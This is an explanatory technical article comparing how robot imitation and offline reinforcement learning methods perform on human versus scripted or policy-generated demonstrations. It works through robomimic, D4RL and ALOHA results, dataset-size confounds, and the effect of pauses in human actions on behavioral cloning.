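# How imitation and reward learning perform on human rather than scripted or policy-generated demonstrations

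## Demonstrations, learning methods and datasets used in the comparison

Imitation learning trains a robot from recorded attempts at a task, such as lifting a cube off a table. Each recording, called a demonstration, is a sequence of observations and the actions that went with them. A neural network is trained on these demonstrations to produce a policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses into how it should move. Reward learning instead searches for the policy that collects the most reward, a number that measures how well the task went. The reward is either written by hand or inferred from demonstrations.

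People can supply demonstrations by operating the robot, but their time is expensive, so many researchers have used demonstrations generated by computer programs instead. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, described this as a recent trend in benchmarks and advised caution because people differ in skill and strategy and may act on information missing from the current observation. A method that outperforms others on machine-generated demonstrations may do worse than them on human ones, or it may improve, so a claim about "human data" is hard to interpret unless the method, the dataset and the alternative are specified.

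Most of the measurements come from three collections of simulated robot tasks. The first is robomimic, which Mandlekar and colleagues released with their study. The second is *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark suite for learning from fixed datasets. The third is a pair of two-armed tasks from *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), a paper mainly about ALOHA, a rig for operating two robot arms by hand.

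### Human, scripted and policy-generated demonstrations

A human demonstration is a recording of a person teleoperating, or remotely controlling, a real or simulated robot. The equipment varies widely. The robomimic operators moved a simulated arm with a smartphone while watching a video stream in a web browser, some of them thousands of miles from the server. The ALOHA operator held a pair of small "leader" arms, and the simulated robot copied their joint angles.

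A scripted demonstration comes from a controller that an engineer wrote. In D4RL's maze tasks, for example, a planner lays out waypoints and a simple feedback controller steers toward each in turn. Scripts often use information that learners lack. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that the scripted demonstrators in two earlier benchmarks, RLBench and Ravens, read the simulator's true state, including the exact position of every object. The "human" driving data in D4RL's traffic domain are also scripted, because they come from a hand-designed model of how people drive.

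To generate demonstrations from a policy, researchers run one they have already trained, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward). The quality of the demonstrations depends on when they stop training. An early copy of the policy performs poorly, a late one may be near-expert, and a dataset can mix the two in any proportion. This approach works only for tasks that reinforcement learning can already do.

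### Three families of learner

Behavioral cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. Write $s$ for the observation, $a$ for the demonstrator's action, $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset and $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. In the form that Mandlekar and colleagues give, training minimizes the squared gap between the policy's action and the recorded one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\lVert \pi_\theta(s)-a\rVert^2$$

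Behavioral cloning needs only pairs of observations and actions, with no reward and no access to the robot during training. However, it treats every recorded action as correct, even a fumbled grasp.

Several methods in the comparison are variants of behavioral cloning. BC-RNN replaces the plain network with a recurrent one, whose hidden state carries information from earlier observations. Hierarchical behavioral cloning (HBC) uses a high-level network to predict a future observation as a goal and a low-level network to produce the actions for reaching it. ACT, the method of Zhao and colleagues, predicts the next $k$ actions together as a chunk. Its training loss is the absolute error over the chunk plus a penalty on a "style" variable that captures differences between demonstrations.

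Offline reinforcement learning has a different aim. It looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{using only the transitions in } \mathcal{D}$$

Offline reinforcement learning needs a reward for every recorded step. With these rewards, it can in principle do better than the demonstrator by keeping the good actions and dropping the bad ones. In robomimic, the reward is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise.

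Learning from only the transitions in $\mathcal{D}$ is difficult. Most of these methods train a Q-network, which estimates how much future reward follows from taking a given action in a given state. To update the estimate for one step, the algorithm adds the reward received to the highest Q-value available at the next step. That value can belong to an action that never appears in the data, and the network's estimate for it may be far too high. Without further trials to correct it, the error spreads backward to earlier steps.

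Batch-Constrained Q-Learning (BCQ) deals with this by fitting a second network that generates actions resembling the recorded ones. It samples a few candidates from that network and takes the maximum estimated value over only those. BCQ therefore relies partly on imitation, and if the generator models the demonstrator badly, the Q-network will receive bad candidates. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) lowers the estimated value of actions that the data do not support. IRIS combines value estimates with a hierarchical, history-dependent policy much like HBC's.

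Adversarial imitation learning does without recorded rewards and infers one as it goes. A discriminator $d_\phi(s,a)$ is a classifier that outputs a number near 1 for behavior that looks like the demonstrator's and near 0 for the policy's own. The two networks train against each other:

$$\min_\pi \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log d_\phi(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big[\log\big(1-d_\phi(s,a)\big)\big]$$

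The policy improves by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the discriminator misclassifies its behavior as the demonstrator's. Unlike the other two families, adversarial methods need a simulator or robot that the policy can control throughout training. None of the three studies above ran an adversarial method, so evidence on this family has to come from elsewhere.

### How the robomimic datasets were made

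The machine-generated dataset, MG, comes from an agent that Mandlekar and colleagues trained with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained it for 2.4 million steps on Lift (pick up a cube) and 7.2 million on Can (move a can from one bin to another). They saved a checkpoint, or copy of the agent, every 600,000 steps, which gave 5 checkpoints for Lift and 13 for Can, and ran each for 300 episodes of 150 steps. The agent learned from a dense reward that gave credit for partial progress, but the recorded episodes include only an all-or-nothing reward.

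Most of these checkpoints never completed the task, while the last few reached success rates of roughly 70 to 80 percent. MG therefore consists mostly of failures with some competent behavior, much like the mixed datasets on which offline reinforcement learning was developed. It covers only two tasks because the agent could not solve the other three simulated tasks, even after substantial tuning: Square (fit a nut over a rod), Transport (two arms pass a hammer between them) and Tool Hang (assemble a frame and hang a wrench on it).

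The human demonstrations come in two kinds of dataset. PH, for "proficient human", has 200 demonstrations per task by one experienced operator. MH, for "multi-human", has 300 per task, with 50 from each of six operators, whom the researchers grouped as two "better", two "okay" and two "worse". Transport is an exception because it takes two people to control its two arms. Its PH set has 300 demonstrations by two proficient operators working together, and its MH set has 50 from each of six pairs of operators. Tool Hang has no MH set.

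Operators grouped as more skilled generally finished faster. On Can, the "better" pair averaged 143 time steps per demonstration and the "worse" pair 304, compared with 116 for the PH operator. For a small diagnostic set, Can-Paired, one operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one placing the can in the correct bin and the other throwing it out of reach.

The number of demonstrations doesn't show how unequal the sets are in size. The human step counts below for Lift and Can are the number of demonstrations multiplied by their average length.

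| Dataset | Demonstrator | Demonstrations | Time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift MG | 5 checkpoints of one agent | 1,500 | 225,000 |
| Lift PH | 1 person | 200 | about 9,600 |
| Lift MH | 6 people | 300 | about 31,200 |
| Can MG | 13 checkpoints of one agent | 3,900 | 585,000 |
| Can PH | 1 person | 200 | about 23,200 |
| Can MH | 6 people | 300 | about 62,700 |
| Adroit door, human | people | 25 | 6,729 |
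| Adroit door, expert | fine-tuned policy | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |

On both robomimic tasks, MG has more than twenty times as many steps as PH. MG and PH also differ in the kind of demonstrator and the share of failures, so no single score can separate the effects of these three differences.

### How the D4RL datasets were made

Two parts of D4RL contain human demonstrations. Adroit is a simulated robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom and four tasks: twirling a pen, hammering a nail, opening a door and moving a ball. Each task comes with a "human" set of 25 trajectories, an "expert" set from a policy that reinforcement learning had fine-tuned, and a "cloned" set. (TensorFlow's dataset catalog differs on one count: TensorFlow lists 50 episodes in its v0 human file for the door.)

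Fu and colleagues meant the cloned set to mimic the data a practitioner would have after training an imitating policy on a few demonstrations and running it to collect more. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Park and Lee, 2025) describes the set in more detail. Half of it is 2,500 rollouts of a behavioral cloning policy, and the other half is the 25 human demonstrations, each copied about a hundred times to match that number. The cloned set therefore adds many policy rollouts but no new human behavior to what is in the human set.

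The difference in dataset size is an even bigger problem in Adroit than in robomimic. The human sets contain 5,000 to 11,310 time steps and the expert sets 500,000 to a million, which makes the expert sets 88 to 149 times as large, depending on the task. Fu and colleagues read the poor results of algorithms on the human sets as a possible sign that methods need to get more out of limited data. The results could also mean that human behavior is hard to learn from, and the Adroit results alone cannot show which explanation is right.

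The other part is FrankaKitchen, where a robot arm has to bring a kitchen into a desired state, for instance with the microwave and a cabinet open, the kettle on the top burner and the light on. Its three datasets are human demonstrations that Gupta and colleagues recorded in 2019 for their work on relay policy learning. (The summary table in the D4RL paper labels them "Policy", which contradicts the paper's text.) In the "complete" set, which has 3,680 time steps, the robot does all the required subtasks in order. The "partial" and "mixed" sets have 136,950 steps each and include subtasks unrelated to the goal. Part of the "partial" set solves the whole task, but no trajectory in "mixed" does, so a learner using "mixed" has to join pieces of different recordings. Because FrankaKitchen has no machine-generated counterpart, it can show how methods rank on human data but not how using human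 data changes the results.

### The simulated ALOHA tasks

Zhao and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison. They recorded 50 successful demonstrations from a scripted policy and 50 from a person for each of two simulated tasks. In Cube Transfer, one arm picks up a cube and places it in the other arm's gripper, with about a centimeter to spare. In Bimanual Insertion, the arms pick up a peg and a socket and join them in mid-air, with a clearance of about 5 millimeters. The person controlled the simulated robot with ALOHA's leader arms while watching it on a monitor.

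The scripted and human datasets contain the same number of demonstrations and no failures, so the remaining difference is in the behavior itself. Zhao and colleagues describe the scripted data as fully deterministic, whereas human demonstrations vary even when one person records them all. In their example, a real-robot task where one gripper passes a strip of tape to the other, the handover happens at a slightly different place every time because the operator has nothing to line it up with. The comparison is limited by its small scale, with two tasks and apparently one operator.

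No task in the three collections has human, scripted and policy-generated demonstrations. ALOHA compares human demonstrations with scripted ones, while robomimic and Adroit compare human demonstrations with those from trained policies.

### Success rates and normalized scores

The success rate is the percentage of test episodes in which the policy completes the task. Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy on 50 episodes at regular intervals during training, then averaged the best results from three training runs with different random seeds. With 50 episodes and a true success rate of 50 percent, a single test has a standard error of about 7 points, so small gaps are weak evidence of a real difference. On Lift, Can and Square, policies trained on MG or PH get 400 steps to finish, while those trained on MH get 500 because the demonstrations are slower. Zhao and colleagues also ran three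 seeds of 50 episodes in simulation, but for ACT they tested the checkpoint with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations. This is stricter than taking the best of many tests, so robomimic and ALOHA percentages are not directly comparable.

D4RL reports a normalized score instead. It takes the return, meaning the total reward in an episode, and places it on a scale between two reference points:

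$$\text{score} = 100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert return}-\text{random return}}$$

The random return is the average over 100 episodes of an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random. In the published results for the Adroit door task, a raw return of −56.5 corresponds to a score of 0.0 and a raw return of 2,980.1 to a score of 103.4. The difference between the expert and random returns is therefore (2,980.1 + 56.5) / 1.034, or about 2,937, and the expert return is about 2,880. Behavioral cloning trained on the door expert set had a raw return of 969.4. Adding 56.5, dividing by 2,937 and multiplying by 100 gives its published score of 34.9.

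The score of 34.9 means that the policy's return was about a third of the way from that of random motion to that of the expert, not that the policy opened the door in 34.9 percent of episodes. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100, and the meaning of 100 differs between domains. For FrankaKitchen, 100 is an estimate of the maximum possible score. The published pairs of raw and normalized values imply that this maximum is 4, so a normalized score of 50 corresponds to a return of 2.

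For Adroit, a score of 100 corresponds to an expert policy that Fu and colleagues describe as trained by behavioral cloning on human demonstrations and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. The "expert" recordings are described as data from a fine-tuned policy, which suggests that they come from a policy of the same kind. If so, Adroit compares raw human behavior with human behavior refined by reinforcement learning, and a gap between the two sets doesn't show how human demonstrations compare with those of a policy that learned the task on its own.

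## How much success changes when people replace machine demonstrators

The simulated ALOHA tasks give the most direct measurement, because Zhao and colleagues trained the same learners on equal numbers of scripted and human demonstrations. Every learner succeeded less often when trained on the human demonstrations. On most Adroit tasks, behavioral cloning's success rate drops even more, but the human datasets are about a hundredth the size of the expert datasets. In robomimic, by contrast, behavioral cloning does much better on human demonstrations than on machine-generated ones.

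### Scripted and human demonstrations on the ALOHA tasks

Besides ACT, Zhao and colleagues tested four older learners. BC-ConvMLP is behavioral cloning from the current camera images. BeT and RT-1 are transformer networks that read a history of observations and predict one action at a time. VINN finds the demonstration images most similar to the robot's current view and averages the actions recorded with them, without using a policy network. The table gives the percentage of test episodes that reached each stage of the task, with results from scripted data before the slash and from human data after it.

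| Learner | Cube touched | Cube lifted | Cube transferred | Parts grasped | Parts in contact | Peg inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-ConvMLP | 34 / 3 | 17 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| BeT | 60 / 16 | 51 / 13 | 27 / 1 | 21 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 3 / 0 |
| RT-1 | 44 / 4 | 33 / 2 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| VINN | 13 / 17 | 9 / 11 | 3 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| ACT | 97 / 82 | 90 / 60 | 86 / 50 | 93 / 76 | 90 / 66 | 32 / 20 |

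When human demonstrations replace scripted ones, ACT's success rate drops from 86 to 50 percent on Cube Transfer and from 32 to 20 percent on Bimanual Insertion. The first drop is three times as large in percentage points, but the relative drops are similar (42 and 38 percent). Among the older learners, only BeT succeeds often enough with scripted data for a large drop to be possible, and its success on Cube Transfer falls almost to zero with human data. The other three finish at most 3 percent of episodes even with scripted data, so their final scores can barely fall. Their results on the early stages of the task show the difference better. BC-ConvMLP, for instance, touches the cube in 34 percent of episodes after training on scripted data and in 3 percent after training on human data.

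VINN is a partial exception because it touches and lifts the cube slightly more often with human data, although it never completes the transfer. The differences of 2 and 4 points are within the sampling error for 150 episodes, so they are weak evidence that human data helped, but they show that the early-stage drop isn't universal.

When trained on scripted demonstrations, ACT lifts the cube in 93 percent of the episodes in which it touches the cube, and hands it over in 96 percent of those in which it lifts it. With human demonstrations, these rates fall to 73 and 83 percent. Insertion is hard with either kind of data. Once the peg and socket are touching, ACT completes the insertion 36 percent of the time with scripted data and 30 percent with human data. Most of the 12-point drop on Bimanual Insertion therefore comes from failures to grasp the parts and bring them together, before the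 step that needs the most precision.

If the 150 episodes behind each score were independent, the standard error of the difference between ACT's scores with scripted and human demonstrations would be about 5 points on either task. The 36-point gap on Cube Transfer is much larger than that, and the 12-point gap on Bimanual Insertion is a little over two standard errors. But the episodes come from only three training runs, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how much the runs differed. The released evaluation script also reuses the same 50 starting positions each time, so the tests cover less variety than 150 independent episodes would.

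Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to randomness in human demonstrations and to people performing the same task in several ways. The comparison measures the drop but doesn't test that explanation.

### A re-run of ACT in 2026

Kang (2026), in *The Latent That Never Was*, retrained ACT on the two tasks and tested most of the resulting policies from 512 starting positions. Kang was investigating whether ACT's encoder, which computes the style variable during training, improves success, and did not set out to compare demonstrators. However, the results for human and scripted demonstrations appear in separate rows of the same table. Within each implementation, these rows share the code, the number of training steps and the number of demonstrations, so they can be compared.

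Kang used the original ACT code and nanoACT, a compact adaptation of a newer implementation. The table below gives success rates in percent after 100,000 training steps, with the standard deviation across three training runs in parentheses. The gaps are the differences between these success rates.

| Code | Cube, scripted | Cube, human | Gap | Insertion, scripted | Insertion, human | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
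| Original, with encoder | 88.3 (1.4) | 78.8 (8.0) | 9.5 | 50.4 (1.7) | 17.1 (0.8) | 33.3 |
| Original, without encoder | 90.0 (1.3) | 74.5 (2.2) | 15.5 | 48.8 (7.8) | 16.9 (1.1) | 31.9 |
| nanoACT, with encoder | 97.4 (0.2) | 74.4 (2.8) | 23.0 | 49.6 (13.2) | 15.5 (3.0) | 34.1 |
| nanoACT, without encoder | 97.5 (0.4) | 74.2 (1.4) | 23.3 | 57.2 (8.1) | 13.7 (3.4) | 43.5 |

Human data gives the lower score in all eight pairs, which matches the direction of the 2023 result, but the sizes of the gaps differ. In 2023, the gap was 36 points on Cube Transfer and 12 on Bimanual Insertion. In the re-run, it is 10 to 23 points on Cube Transfer and 32 to 44 on Bimanual Insertion. The smallest gap, 9.5 points, is the least certain because the three human-trained policies behind it varied widely.

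Training and testing choices probably account for part of the change. In these rows, Kang tested the final checkpoint and had the robot carry out each predicted chunk in full before observing again. Zhao and colleagues chose the checkpoint by its error on held-out data and used temporal ensembling, which predicts a new chunk at every step and averages the overlapping predictions.

Training length, checkpoint selection and action execution can affect measured success more than the demonstrator does. Using the original code, the encoder and the human Cube Transfer data, Kang measured 35.9 percent success after 10,000 training steps with the 2023 selection and execution rules. The final checkpoint from the same training budget reached 58.6 percent when executing full chunks, and the final checkpoint after 100,000 steps reached 78.8 percent. These results span 43 points on one set of demonstrations,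 more than the 36-point gap that Zhao and colleagues published between two sets. A short training run would exaggerate the gap between scripted and human demonstrations if policies learn scripted behavior faster, but Kang gives no scripted results at 10,000 steps, so it is unclear whether they do.

Two other differences affect the comparison between rows. The first is episode length. On Bimanual Insertion, policies trained on human data had 500 steps to finish, while those trained on scripted data had 400. If the extra time had any effect, it should have helped the human-trained policies, so it can't explain why they did worse. On Cube Transfer, both had 400 steps.

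Video compression may have lowered the human scores and widened the gap. Kang recovered the human demonstrations from a later public release in which lossy compression had altered the camera images, and labels only the human rows as using converted images. The joint positions and actions matched the original episodes that Kang could retrieve.

Kang repeated the encoder test on the original images. After 10,000 steps, removing the encoder had raised average success by 19.1 points on the converted images but lowered it by 3.3 points on the originals. The effect changed by about 22 points, so at least one of the two success rates, with or without the encoder, must have changed by 11 points or more. Some of that change may be chance, since the first test used three pairs of training runs and the second used ten. Still, an 11-point change is larger than the 9.5-point gap on Cube Transfer, but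 only about a third of the gaps on Bimanual Insertion, which are therefore harder to explain by image quality alone.

### Behavioral cloning on the Adroit hand

The largest drops in success are in D4RL. Fu and colleagues trained behavioral cloning on the human and expert datasets for each of the four Adroit tasks and averaged the normalized scores over three seeds.

| Task | Human set | Expert set | Size of expert set relative to human set, in steps |
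|---|---|---|---|
| Twirl a pen | 34.4 | 85.1 | 100 times |
| Hammer a nail | 1.5 | 125.6 | 88 times |
| Open a door | 0.5 | 34.9 | 149 times |
| Move a ball | 0.0 | 101.3 | 101 times |

A policy cloned from human demonstrations does hardly better than random motion on three of the four tasks. A policy cloned from the expert set outperforms the reference expert on the hammer and ball tasks but is weak on the door task. Several offline reinforcement learning methods score above 100 on the door task with the same data, so cloning's low score there reflects a limit of the method rather than a lack of good behavior in the recordings.

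With 25 human trajectories against 5,000 expert ones, quantity alone could produce a gap of this kind, so the gap doesn't establish that people are poor demonstrators for a robot hand. A cloned policy has to generalize from the situations in its data, and 25 recordings show the object in few positions and include few examples of recovering from a slip. When the hand drifts into an unfamiliar position, the policy predicts a worse action, which takes the hand further from anything in the data. Five thousand recordings would cover more of these positions, whether people or machines made them.

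The human and expert sets differ in size as well as source, with few human demonstrations and many expert ones. The comparison lacks a small expert set and a large human set, either of which would help separate the two effects. Collecting thousands of human demonstrations would be expensive, but a researcher could train on 25 of the existing expert trajectories. If behavioral cloning still scored near 100 on the hammer task, the human source would be the likely cause of the drop on human data. If the score fell to 1 or 2, the smaller number of demonstrations would be enough to explain the drop.

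### Partial evidence on quantity

D4RL's "cloned" sets, which combine copies of the human demonstrations with rollouts of an imitating policy, have as many time steps as the expert sets. They therefore partly test whether step count explains the gap between results on the human and expert sets. Behavioral cloning scores 56.9 on the pen's cloned set, up from 34.4 on the human set, but stays between −0.1 and 0.8 on the other three tasks. Since the gap remains, step count can't be the whole explanation. The results don't show what thousands of new human demonstrations would do, because copies add no new situations and the imitating policy was probably weak.

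In Robomimic, Mandlekar and colleagues retrained BC-RNN on 50 and 20 percent of each human dataset. With 20 percent, it still succeeded 75 to 100 percent of the time on Lift and Can, but either reduction substantially lowered success on Square and Transport. A fifth of a PH dataset is 40 demonstrations, not many more than Adroit's 25. Small human datasets can therefore be enough for simple tasks but too small for harder ones, and controlling the Adroit hand is more like the harder tasks.

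Later studies tested better learners on the same unequal Adroit sets. In 2025, Park and colleagues reported scores for several offline reinforcement learning methods, including AWAC, which gives more weight to recorded actions that it estimates to be better than average. Before they added their pretraining step, AWAC scored 146.2 on the pen task's human set and 164.0 on its expert set. On the door task, it scored 60.8 and 106.7. Almost the full gap remained on the hammer task (8.0 human, 130.1 expert) and the ball task (1.5 human, 109.7 expert).

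On the pen task, another learner scored far higher than cloning did with the same 25 human demonstrations, so a low cloning score doesn't prove that the demonstrations lack the necessary information. However, the AWAC scores are inflated because Park and colleagues tested each policy every 5,000 steps over a million training steps, with five episodes per test, and reported the best score. Picking the best of about 200 small tests raises an erratic policy's score more than a steady one's, and policies trained on small human datasets are likely to be more erratic.

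Park and colleagues also trained on 1 to 30 percent of the data for simulated walking robots, but those datasets contain no human demonstrations. They kept the Adroit datasets at their original sizes. Researchers have compared human and machine datasets of equal size in adversarial imitation, but there the policy also practices in the simulator, so the result may not hold for behavioral cloning.

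### Robomimic, where human demonstrations win

All three imitation learners that Mandlekar and colleagues tested succeeded far less often when trained on robomimic's machine-generated (MG) sets than on its proficient-human (PH) sets, even though the MG sets are much larger. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Learner | Lift MG | Lift PH | Can MG | Can PH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 65.3 | 100.0 | 64.7 | 95.3 |
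| BC-RNN | 70.7 | 100.0 | 68.7 | 100.0 |
| HBC | 47.3 | 100.0 | 40.7 | 100.0 |

The success rate of plain behavioral cloning rises by 34.7 percentage points on Lift and 30.6 on Can when the demonstrations come from a person instead of a reinforcement learning agent. The gain doesn't depend on using the most skilled operator, since behavioral cloning trained on the mixed-skill MH sets succeeds 100 percent of the time on Lift and 86.0 percent on Can.

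This is probably because MG consists mostly of failures, and behavioral cloning copies the aimless movements of early checkpoints along with the successful grasps of later ones. In the human datasets, even the less skilled operators were trying to complete the task.

Behavioral cloning does surprisingly well on MG. The cloned policy succeeds in about 65 percent of its tests, yet fewer than 40 percent of the recorded episodes can have ended in success if more than half the checkpoints never succeeded and the others succeeded at most 80 percent of the time. One reason may be that the test allows 400 steps, while the MG episodes lasted 150, so a policy that misses its first grasp can try again. Another may be that only a competent checkpoint regularly gets the gripper around the object, so the data for those later moments come mostly from good behavior. The reported score is also the best from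 a series of tests during training.

Mandlekar and colleagues trained on every MG episode but held back 10 percent of each human set for validation, which favored MG. MG and PH policies had the same time limit. The human advantage is therefore unlikely to come from a more lenient test.

These scores still don't show that people demonstrate better than trained policies in general. A fairer comparison would replace MG's mixture with data from the final checkpoint alone, or only its successful episodes, but the main results include neither. The ALOHA script, by contrast, contributed only successful demonstrations. Success fell when a person replaced a reliable script and rose when a person replaced a half-trained agent, but these results don't conflict, because the machine demonstrators were so different.

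### Results on physical robots

Zhao et al. and Mandlekar et al. also trained physical robots, but only on human demonstrations, so their results don't measure the effect of changing the demonstrator. They can still show whether training on human data generally limits success to the low scores seen in simulation.

With 50 human demonstrations, ACT put a battery into a remote control in 96 percent of 25 trials and opened a sealable plastic bag in 88 percent. It put a shoe on a model foot in 92 percent, opened a small lidded cup in 84 percent and hung a strip of tape on a box in 64 percent. It threaded a velcro cable tie in only 20 percent of trials, despite having 100 demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues blame that result partly on the black tie being hard to see against a dark background in the camera images.

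The success rates on five of these tasks are higher than ACT's published 50 and 20 percent on the simulated tasks with human data. The tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but human demonstrations evidently don't prevent high success. The operator of the physical robot could see the objects directly, while the operator in simulation watched them on a monitor, which may be one factor in the difference.

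Mandlekar and colleagues collected 200 demonstrations from one operator for each of three physical tasks and tested the final BC-RNN checkpoint over 30 attempts. It succeeded in 96.7 percent of attempts on Lift, 73.3 percent on Can and 3.3 percent on Tool Hang. They did no tuning on the physical robot and describe the results as a lower bound. Success again varied very widely across tasks even though the demonstrator was always human, so a physical comparison of people and trained policies as demonstrators would have to use the same task for both.

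### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison needs equal amounts of human and scripted data, counted either in demonstrations or in time steps. People often take longer than a script, so the same number of demonstrations can give the human set more time steps. Matching time steps would instead give it fewer demonstrations and so fewer starting positions. It is better to train on several sizes of each set and plot success against both counts. If the human curve lies below the scripted one but reaches the same level with more data, people are a less efficient source. If it levels off lower, more of the same data won't close the gap.

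The human and machine demonstrations should also include the same share of failures. The simplest approach is to keep only successful episodes from each source, as Zhao and colleagues did. A study of imperfect demonstrations could match the success rates instead, but equal success rates don't guarantee equal quality. For example, a person who drops the can and picks it up again and an agent that pushes it around at random may both succeed.

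To compare human and machine demonstrations fairly, the recordings need the same cameras, image compression and range of starting positions. Control equipment is harder to match because a script doesn't need any, and the equipment can greatly affect how people perform. In a study of six people new to ALOHA, Zhao and colleagues lowered the rate at which the robot followed the operator's movements from 50 to 5 times a second. The average time to thread a zip tie rose from 20 to 33 seconds, and the time to separate two plastic cups rose from 10 to 16. They measured only the operators' speed, not policies trained on the recordings. Still, a slow or awkward interface will change a person's demonstrations, and in a comparison with a script, that change would be mistaken for an effect of using a person.

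Researchers should test every policy from the same starting positions and with the same time limit. The limit should be long enough for the slower demonstrator's pace, because a policy that copies a careful person may need more time to succeed than a limit chosen for a fast script allows. Researchers can check that it is long enough by extending it until the success rate stops rising.

Kang found a range of 36 to 79 percent on a single human dataset, so one training length and one rule for choosing checkpoints aren't enough to establish the size of a gap. Settings can also favor one source of demonstrations. If researchers tune a learner on scripted data and apply it unchanged to human data, part of the drop will come from the tuning. Zhao and colleagues tuned the four older learners on Cube Transfer, but they don't say which of the two demonstration sets they used.

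More test episodes won't make up for too few training runs. Kang tested policies from 512 starting positions, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the encoder's effect on Cube Transfer was still about plus or minus 21 points, because there were only three pairs of runs and their results differed. With ten pairs, on the original images and averaged over both tasks, the interval was about plus or minus 10 points. A study designed to detect a 10-point difference between demonstrators would probably need at least ten pairs.

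The ALOHA comparison also used only one script and apparently only one person, so its result may not hold for other demonstrators. A more varied script might be harder to imitate, and a more consistent operator might be easier. Testing several operators and several scripts per task would show whether the gap between human and scripted demonstrations is larger than the differences within each group.

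## Pauses, memory and hidden cues in human actions

Plain behavioral cloning assumes that the demonstrator is Markovian, meaning that their next action depends only on the current observation. People often aren't. An operator may stop to think before a difficult grasp, so the same view of the scene is paired with staying still at the start of the pause and moving at the end. After missing a peg from the left, an operator may try from the right, although nothing on the table has changed. Operators can also respond to cues that the policy never receives.

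Mandlekar and colleagues list the control device, past actions and the history of the episode as possible influences on what a person does next. Video delay was probably another, because the robomimic operators worked from a video stream and any delay in it would have made them respond to slightly earlier images.

Scripted controllers can be non-Markovian too. In D4RL's Maze2D tasks, the controller stores which waypoints it has reached, so it may turn left at a junction on one trip and right at the same junction on another. The AntMaze tasks use the same waypoint generator to direct a four-legged robot. Fu and colleagues warn that methods that estimate the demonstrator's action probabilities will make extra errors on such data if they assume a Markovian demonstrator. A gap between results on human and scripted data therefore can't be attributed to memory just because a person provided one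 set of demonstrations.

### A ten-step pause

Suppose a person brings the gripper above a cube, waits ten steps while nothing changes, and then moves down at speed $m$. The recording now has eleven steps with the same observation. The action is 0 in ten of them and $m$ in the last. What a policy learns from these steps depends on its training loss. If it predicts a single action $c$, the two common losses are

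$$10c^2+(c-m)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 10\,|c|+|c-m|$$

The squared error on the left is smallest at $c=m/11$, the average of the recorded actions, and the absolute error on the right is smallest at $c=0$, their median.

If trained with squared error, the robot moves downward at an eleventh of the demonstrated speed. This may do little harm, because even slow movement changes the observation, and the robot soon reaches positions where the person was moving at full speed. But if the action after the pause were to close the gripper, the robot would perform only an eleventh of that action and might not hold the cube. If trained with absolute error, the robot doesn't move, so the observation never changes and the robot stays there for the rest of the episode. Zhao and colleagues report that robots running the older learners in their comparison could pause indefinitely in certain states.

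A policy can also learn the whole distribution of actions and sample from it. It then has a 1 in 11 chance of moving at each step. It moves on the eleventh step on average, as the person did, but the standard deviation is $\sqrt{110}$, or about 10.5 steps. It moves on the first step 9 percent of the time, and 12 percent of the time it is still waiting after 22 steps.

Giving the policy past observations can remove the ambiguity if the history is long enough. With the current observation and the ten before it, the policy can identify the eleventh step, because the approach to the cube has just dropped out of the window. With only five past observations, steps 6 to 11 still look the same, and the squared-error prediction is $m/6$. A sampling policy with this shorter window always waits five steps, then has a 1 in 6 chance of moving at each step. It still moves at step 11 on average, but the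 standard deviation falls to about 5.5 steps. A recurrent network such as BC-RNN could learn to count the steps, but BC-RNN resets its hidden state at fixed intervals, and a reset during the pause would erase the count.

History helps a policy only if it contains the reason for the person's action. If the person waits three steps on one occasion and thirty on another, and the recording doesn't contain the cause of the difference, the policy can't predict when to move, however much history it has.

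A policy that predicts action chunks, as ACT does, can handle the pause without any history if the robot carries out the chunk in full. A chunk that begins during the approach can cover the whole pause and the movement that follows. It already specifies how long to wait, so the policy doesn't have to detect when the pause ends.

A chunk that begins in mid-pause is still ambiguous, because the same observation now has eleven continuations in the data, from "wait ten steps, then move" to "move now". Suppose the person keeps moving at speed $m$ after the pause. At position $j$ in the chunk, for $j$ up to 11, $j$ of the eleven continuations have started to move. Minimizing squared error therefore produces a gradual acceleration, with speed $jm/11$ at position $j$. Minimizing absolute error produces no movement for five steps and full speed from the sixth, however much of the pause had already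 passed. This timing is usually wrong, but the robot does start moving again. With absolute error, a chunk of five actions or fewer would contain no movement, and the robot would freeze just as it does without chunks.

### Behavioral cloning with and without memory

Robomimic directly compares plain behavioral cloning (BC) with BC-RNN on human data. Mandlekar and colleagues trained each learner on two kinds of input, camera images and "low-dimensional" observations, which include the exact positions of objects. The table gives success rates in percent. Lift is missing from the human rows because both learners reached 100 percent on it.

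| Dataset | BC, low-dimensional | BC-RNN, low-dimensional | BC, images | BC-RNN, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift MG | 65.3 | 70.7 | – | – |
| Can MG | 64.7 | 68.7 | – | – |
| Can PH | 95.3 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 98.0 |
| Square PH | 78.7 | 84.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Transport PH | 17.3 | 71.3 | 55.3 | 72.0 |
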